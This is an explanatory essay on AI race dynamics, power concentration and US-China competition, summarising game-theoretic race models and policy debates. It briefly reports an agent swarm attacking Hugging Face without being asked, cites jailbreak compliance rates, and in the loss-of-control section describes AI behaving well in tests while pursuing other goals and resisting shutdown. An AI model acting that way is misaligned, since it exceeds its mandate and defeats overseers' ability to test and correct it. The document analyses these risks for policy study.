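In July Altman had gone further, saying on a podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined. He warned that this would bring disaster in the long term, even if it offered some safety in the short term. His warning directly answers the idea of a benevolent winner who protects everyone from careless rivals.

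He has an interest in the answer. In the November interview he also said that OpenAI had the most users, the best brand and the best stack "from chips to data centers to models", and a company in that position benefits if the public regards the present handful of laboratories as a healthy balance. In the quoted passages, he did not explain why concentration would be unstable. There are still reasons to think rivals could check one another. If several developers have similar models, a government or customer that one of them threatens can turn to another, and a developer that builds its own political preferences into its model cannot impose them on everybody. Each developer also has engineers who can notice what the others are doing, and a commercial reason to publicize it.

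AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a version of this for the AI systems themselves in a 2007 Stanford talk, which a participant in Grace's discussion transcribed. He argued that people would probably be unable to monitor machines that think faster than they do, but that machines could monitor each other. He imagined a large population of AI systems and humans living under something like a constitution, where all of them would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. He said that thinking on the subject was only beginning and would need economists, psychologists and sociologists.

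States check one another through the balance of power. Kokotajlo's own history is evidence for this, because the industrial powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could have conquered most of the world if other industrial powers had not stood in the way. When one alliance tried in the 1940s, the rest combined and defeated it. Trade strengthens this check because a country or company grows faster by trading than by shutting itself off, and its trading partners grow too. Those partners can tax the business it does on their territory and spend the money on chips.

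Open-weight models can check a developer's power without any negotiation. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, raise the price or switch the model off for users it dislikes, and no government can easily do so on its behalf. The largest test so far is Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and published in full on 27 July. After some American officials responded by calling for restrictions on access to Chinese models, more than 30 companies and organisations signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Google joined a little later. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. It has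 consistently argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards.

Altman described the choice that summer as one between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and said that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had lost in the long run. But OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* notes that OpenAI had released two open-weight language models by then, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

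That size also limits how widely open weights spread power. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single chip can hold, so running the model requires a cluster of data-centre hardware. Universities, governments and medium-sized companies may be able to afford one, but most individuals have to rent from somebody who can. Altman's image for the single-winner ending is apt because a company that controlled the world's chips would not need to suppress open models, since hardly anyone could run them.

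### What each side has trouble answering

Christiano made the best objection to the single-winner argument in a comment in the same 2014 discussion. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. AI also seemed to him better suited to production than to fighting, which requires large investments in people and equipment. A company on the way to dominance would have to buy enormous numbers of chips, build data centres visible in satellite images, and draw electricity from a grid it doesn't own, all in the territory of a government with an army. Anthropic complied when the United States imposed restrictions on it in June 2026, though these were much milder than confiscation.

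Christiano granted that a very fast change in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but said he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Governments have since begun to prepare, though Infobae notes that no current regulatory framework directly addresses a single company accumulating that much computing power. Confiscation also requires officials to act before they are sure of the danger, against a company on which their own ministries may depend. The single-winner argument is therefore strongest where growth is fast and secret, but fast growth needs hardware that is hard to hide.

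Anyone who expects several rivals to check one another has to explain why they would stay close enough to do so. The number of competitors today is evidence of a balance only as long as φ is about 1 or less, or copying keeps up. If φ rises when AI takes over the research, the balance could disappear within months, with no warning in the years before. Open publication helps less than it seems to, because the leader reads everything the others publish and adds its own secrets. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a larger pool of public knowledge raises every developer's total equally, so the gap between their private hoards stays the same size but shrinks as a proportion of the total. This helps somewhat if capability depends on the total.

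Followers could stop publishing and form a coalition. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work as well as a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face than on millions of transactions. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, and might gain the decisive advantage itself. Altman's merger raises the same problem, because whoever designs a body more powerful than any single developer also has to decide what will check it.

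A close race can also make safety harder. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good for society and the longer-term ones complex. He warned that sharing code and scientific results could leave the contestants so nearly level that whoever takes time for safety loses, a danger that also appears in some formal models of races. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months testing and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead can't unless its rivals agree to wait. More competitors make it harder for one person to hold all the power but may make it easier for everyone to lose control of the machines, so Altman's two "cartoonish" disasters call for partly opposite remedies. Preferring several rivals means judging which disaster is more likely or harder to undo, and Altman has not published an estimate of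 either.

Competition between developers also gives little protection against the elected leader in Davidson's third route. A president who wants AI that will obey him and ignore the law needs only one willing supplier, and with five to choose from he may find one sooner. Competition would help only if the armed forces and ministries used systems from several developers, and if the people in charge of each system could refuse an unlawful order without losing the contract to a competitor.

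## The argument that America must beat China to AGI, and the charge that it is lobbying

Many American founders and officials fear a Chinese victory more than a monopoly at home, and they argue that the United States must reach AGI before China does. Companies also use this argument when they want government contracts, lighter regulation or limits on a competitor, so critics dismiss much of it as lobbying.

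### The argument as its holders make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this argument in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI would be decisive in competition between states, that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, adds that he soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

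In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research institute RAND. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI.

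In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei worried about AI companies and democracies as well as China. Axios quotes him calling China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". But he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

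In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* developed the entente into a plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would grow until, ideally, the whole world had joined. On those terms, China could join only if it gave up much of its surveillance state.

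Even friendly democracies have not always wanted to join the contest with China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the American chip restrictions of October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both still resist some of the details.

OpenAI made a similar case in its 2025 comments to the White House on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and tied all its requests to the rivalry, including those for faster construction of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data.

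### Four premises

The argument holds only if AGI is near, the winner's dominance would last, China is seeking AGI, and a democratic winner would be safer than an authoritarian one. Its proponents rarely defend all four claims at once.

Amodei thinks AGI is near because of scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve predictably as developers use more compute. If the pattern holds for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His claim that it has been proven wrong looks premature. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He is describing his own industry, but OpenAI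 has described the same change.

Timing matters because export controls can hold China back for only a limited number of years. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. The controls might determine who gets AGI first if it arrives well before then, but probably won't if it takes 30 years.

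Amodei expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on weapons research. He thinks a country fighting it with AI three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Taken literally, this equates three years of AI progress with about 450 years of military progress, even counting from the end of the Middle Ages. That is a speed-up of about 150 times, above the 10 to 100 times that Kokotajlo's argument for a single winner starts from.

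Three years is also longer than any lead Anthropic expects. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper's reason for expecting such a lead to last is that a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find more algorithmic improvements and build better models, which then help with the next round of research. But the paper also warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won. China might make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services, so reaching AGI first may not guarantee dominance.

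Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that the argument doesn't explain how a lead in AI would turn into domination. AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units, none of which a higher benchmark score provides. He accepts that a specific gap could be decisive, for example if China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. He also notices that Amodei, in his September essay, warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China.

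Most of the evidence that China seeks AGI shows only that it wants strong AI. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government could do all of this without trying to reach AGI first, and China's main national AI plan doesn't mention AGI. This objection doesn't defeat Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, because he predicted that Beijing would come to see the importance of AGI, not that it already had. The weakness of his prediction is that Beijing's current actions can't disprove it.

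Anthropic thinks a democratic winner would be safer for two reasons. First, authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that limit on their power. Second, Chinese developers publish less safety work. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested a DeepSeek model using a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards). The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

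Those numbers are about misuse, so they are weak evidence on whether American developers are better at keeping control of their own systems. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks (the danger that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". But Amodei's main example of such a failure in the same essay comes from an American company, OpenAI, whose swarm of agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

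An elected government could use the same tools for repression, as Amodei accepts. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and wrote that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. So a democratic winner would be safer only if it adopts limits like these, most of which don't exist yet. Critics also point to Anthropic's own customers. The Decoder mentions the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

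### Slowing down by no more than the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and stay ahead. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal about the dangers from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

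Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this may be illegal without government support.
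3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and look for ways to verify that everyone complies.

Until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei warns that if they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. If the American lead is L months and developers in democracies take D months longer than they otherwise would to reach a given level of capability, the remaining lead is L − D months, assuming China continues at the same speed.

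Amodei called for both slower AI development and restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment because a lead of several months is too short to allow a delay of a year or two. He thought the restrictions could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). If they produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, it would be almost exactly as long as the delay.

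If the United States used its whole lead for safety work, the two countries would be level. Anthropic warns in its own paper that this would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments afraid to regulate. Each month of the lead can be used for safety work or kept as protection against China, but not both. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but that is true only if China also slows down or the lead grows in the meantime.

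China might slow down even without agreeing to. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slowing American development would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If each month of American delay slows China by a fraction c of a month, a delay of D months would reduce a lead of L months to L − (1 − c)D. With a lead of six months and c at one half, democracies could delay by 12 months before China drew level. We don't know c, but Anthropic has some reason to think it is high. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by distilling American models. If so, slower improvement in those models would hold Chinese developers back, and democracies could delay for longer than Amodei suggests.

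The Chinese reaction was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States were restricting China's access to frontier compute at the same time.

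Anthropic responds that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This may be right about bargaining power, since a country that can't catch up has more reason to want the leader to slow down. But that country is also less likely to believe that the leader wants a fair agreement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the main argument in November. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken the objection about China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still refuse, China isn't what stops him from supporting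 a pause.

### Winning as American technology everywhere

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In June, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary also feared a Chinese lead, and Amodei wrote in September that he agreed with Bessent about that danger.

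They agree on the danger but disagree about what winning means. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for exporting that technology widely, removing regulatory barriers and building data centres faster. This policy doesn't depend on AGI being near, and several of the officials behind it doubt that it is.

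Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, later said he didn't love its title, "Winning the Race". In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he compares the United States and China to ships sailing towards a destination they can only dimly imagine. He thinks the two countries understand the competition very differently, but that it is probably still better to arrive first.

The two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. Suppose Nvidia sells a large shipment of advanced chips to a Chinese developer. In Amodei's view, the sale brings a rival closer to the technology that will decide military power, and no revenue makes up for that. Sacks would see a customer building its AI on American hardware and paying an American company instead of a Chinese one. He has argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia calls export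 controls "misguided" and wants America to win by sharing its technology. Amodei thinks people who talk about spreading American AI technology treat AI like the internet or telecommunications, when they should treat it more like nuclear weapons.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chip-maker, produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Beijing also began its large investments in chips before the American controls, so selling to China now would not necessarily end them. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that American imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, the United States would sell compute to China without getting the dependence that Sacks wants in return. However, controls on chip-making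 equipment partly explain Huawei's low output, and Sacks is concerned about what China will do over a longer period.

### The history behind the lobbying charge

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors wrote a paper about how the technology industry used the idea, and one of the four drew on it for the Transformer article. They trace the American fear of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, people have cited China to support many different requests.

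| Year | Who cited China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal | No restrictions on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment |
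| 2024 | A campaign website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win the "AI War" |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws |
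| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political action committee launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | The election of candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda" |

Leading the Future raised more than $100 million. Some companies that warned about China also sold to the U.S. government. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir's chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

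OpenAI was using the argument before it had a product to sell. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials came to think that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The magazine also reported that people inside OpenAI had discussed playing governments against one another, an idea known as the "countries plan". OpenAI has denied this. If the report is accurate, some people at the company saw the rivalry between states as a way to raise money as well as a danger to democracy.

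Amodei attracts a different accusation because he asks for more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so pacing may hurt Anthropic less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is.

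### Whether the charge holds

Critics are right that people fit the argument to policies they already wanted. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since American companies now had serious competition. Amodei concluded that the release made export controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. Someone else could have concluded that the controls had failed. If one event can support such different policies, appealing to competition with China does little to justify any one of them.

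In some cases we can estimate how much a proposed policy would affect the race. Alexander thinks the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Strange Loop Canon's reply to him, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises two more of his estimates. Safety rules would add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs, while export policy could leave the American compute advantage anywhere between 1.7 times and 30 times. If every tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, losing 2 percent of its compute would set the United States back about three to six days. Falling from a 30-fold advantage to a 1.7-fold one would set it back about 15 to 30 months.

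On those numbers, the warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead" was badly exaggerated. The estimate covers only money, and a rule that delayed a finished model for months would set developers back more. Amodei's pacing is meant to delay development by months, so the objection about China is much stronger against his plan than against the California bill.

Alexander also thinks it is inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to China. The administration can reply that both policies spread American technology, which is how it defines winning. But then it shouldn't claim the urgency of a race to AGI. If AI is mainly a market to win, losing some sales to Huawei is a commercial setback, and it's hard to see why "whoever wins AI wins".

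Even so, a claim that helps a company may be true, and some of the people who make this one clearly believe it. Transformer accepts that there are true believers with legitimate concerns. Jason Matheny, whom *Wired* identified as one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls, researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked on national security. Amodei has argued for denying chips to rivals since at least 2024, and he also wants the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, including his own company's. The chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, so his support for them is weaker evidence of sincerity than his support for regulation.

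The critics also have financial connections. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funded RAND and another think tank behind the policy of restricting chips. The article discloses this, and its criticism of policies that its funder helped to promote is hard to explain as simple loyalty to a donor. Who funds each side does not settle whether China is seeking AGI or whether a lead in AI would last.

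Even if the race is a fiction, people can start one by believing in it. American officials who think China is racing might refuse to slow down and might restrict its access to chips. Beijing would then have a reason to see American safety proposals as containment and to spend more on its own chips and models, which American officials could cite as proof that they were right. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw part of this at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The AI Action Plan had just come out, and its opening line described a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

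Some Chinese officials now make a similar argument about American AI. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political security, and he cited the hacking abilities of American models. Bauschard points to a worse possibility, raised in a 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The large lead that Amodei wants as a safety margin could make China think it had little time left to act.

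It is harder to show that the talk itself has caused any of this. Export controls deprive Chinese companies of chips they want to buy, so Beijing would have reason to respond even if no American had mentioned a race. The language also hasn't prevented all cooperation. Later in September, after Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so the agreement is little evidence that they could agree on pacing.

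## The argument that the contest is dangerous whoever wins

People who want America to beat China and people who want to prevent a monopoly both care who reaches AGI first. Other researchers think this matters less than how carefully the winner built its system. They argue that developers can each act reasonably, given what the others are doing, and still together take a risk that none of them would choose. A developer that delays a model for three months of tests is the only one set back by the delay. Its rivals benefit as much as it does if the tests prevent a disaster, and the tests may prevent nothing if a rival launches first.

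### A race that the careful team loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. It began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

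A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that both know the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its hurried AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the follower undercuts whenever

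s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, as Armstrong and colleagues also find. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

When e is 0.4, both teams would prefer complete safety to the outcome they reach. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.5, and the follower would get 0.6 instead of 0.3, even though it loses the race in both cases. But the leader cuts its own safety because it knows that if it chose complete safety, the follower could win with safety just under 0.8 and get about 0.8 instead of 0.6.

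Only the follower's enmity appears in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to undercut. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and using the resulting lead for safety work. The restrictions would increase Δ, but they would also increase e if they made Beijing more afraid of an American victory. Raising Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 would achieve nothing if e rose from 0.4 to 0.6, because Δ/e would still be 0.5.

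Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a number µ. Since safety never exceeds 1, a large µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The authors then looked for an equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

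| What each team knows about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety precautions to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones have reason to gamble, and they are unlikely to win. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

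Adding teams usually increases the danger too, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five is rarely weak enough to take risks.

The 2013 paper placed AI researchers close to the first row of the table, since nobody then knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now compare their models on public leaderboards, which puts them nearer the last row. The paper recommended merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time. It added that secrecy might also help but would make trust harder to build.

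### When a larger disaster deters nobody

In that model, fear of disaster still gives teams some reason to be careful, because winning with low safety is worth little. Tan (2025), a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this restraint can disappear. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, is about the last decision in a race between two players, when each can launch AGI or let the other launch it.

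Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of launching it, and D the damage that a disaster would do to each player. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

- launching: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Launching is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Launching is worth its risks only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A player in this region launches even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival launches.

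Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 20. Players prefer launching to following once V passes 1.25, but launching isn't worth the risk until V passes 6.25. If V is 3, the player that launches expects −2.6 and the other expects −4. Both would be better off if nobody launched, since each would get zero. Doubling D to 40 leaves the first threshold at 1.25 and raises the second to 11.25, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region but doesn't make either player less willing to launch first.

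Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race he describes, waiting gives no protection because the rival launches anyway.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it expects its own AGI to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, launching first reduces everyone's expected damage by 0.1 × D. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". When D is 20, the premium is 2, which is more than the cost of launching, so the player would launch an AGI worth nothing to stop its rival. The people who worry most about disaster could therefore race hardest. If each player thinks it is more careful than the other, at least one of them is wrong.

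The damage cancels only because Tan compares launching now with letting the rival launch now, at the same level of risk. He also assumes that π rises as players spend longer on safety research, so if one player's restraint led its rival to wait another year, the eventual AGI would be safer and waiting would have had some value. His result is therefore strongest in the last days of a very close race and weaker in the years before them.

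Tan thinks that verification, such as chip monitoring and independent audits, would help during those years, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind can take its time. Verification could backfire near the end of the race, because a player that sees its rival about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident that humanity survives, would stop the race, since the prize for winning would be as large as before.

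### Being overtaken, going to war or losing control

In both models, the follower can only launch first or lose, but a country that is losing could also attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) names war as one of three dangers of an American race to superintelligence, along with a rival overtaking the United States and people losing control of AI altogether.

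At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. Like other critics of talk about an AI race, they worry that an American sprint would provoke China into racing.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up military AI, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. A country's AI is harder to measure than its planes and missiles, so two countries might go to war, each expecting to win. Or a country might attack its rival's data centres because it thought the rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

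Rendall and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to doubt that the United States and China would go to war over superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop an apparently harmless software project. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But they argue that leaders may act on unjustified fears, and that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

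The third danger, loss of control, is the main reason to think the contest is dangerous whoever wins, since a country that loses control of its own AI gains nothing by building it first. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, but they largely don't know why it does it. A system might behave well in tests and pursue other goals later, and the most capable models can often tell when researchers are testing them. Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to gather resources and prevent people from shutting it down. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

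These authors and people who want to win the race also disagree about the third danger. If it is easy to make an AI pursue the intended goals, even a hurried developer will probably build a safe one, and racing does little harm. If it is hard and takes time, a hurried win by either country could be a disaster. Rendall and his co-authors think this uncertainty is reason enough for the United States to put safety first, both alone and with other countries.

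### An experiment with a two-pound prize

The models show what a self-interested team would do. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an online game to find out how people actually behave, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. The 338 people in the main analysis were about 28 on average; 44 percent were South African and 11 percent were Polish.

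Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away:

| Choices in a round | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |

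From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. When the game ended, the player who had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

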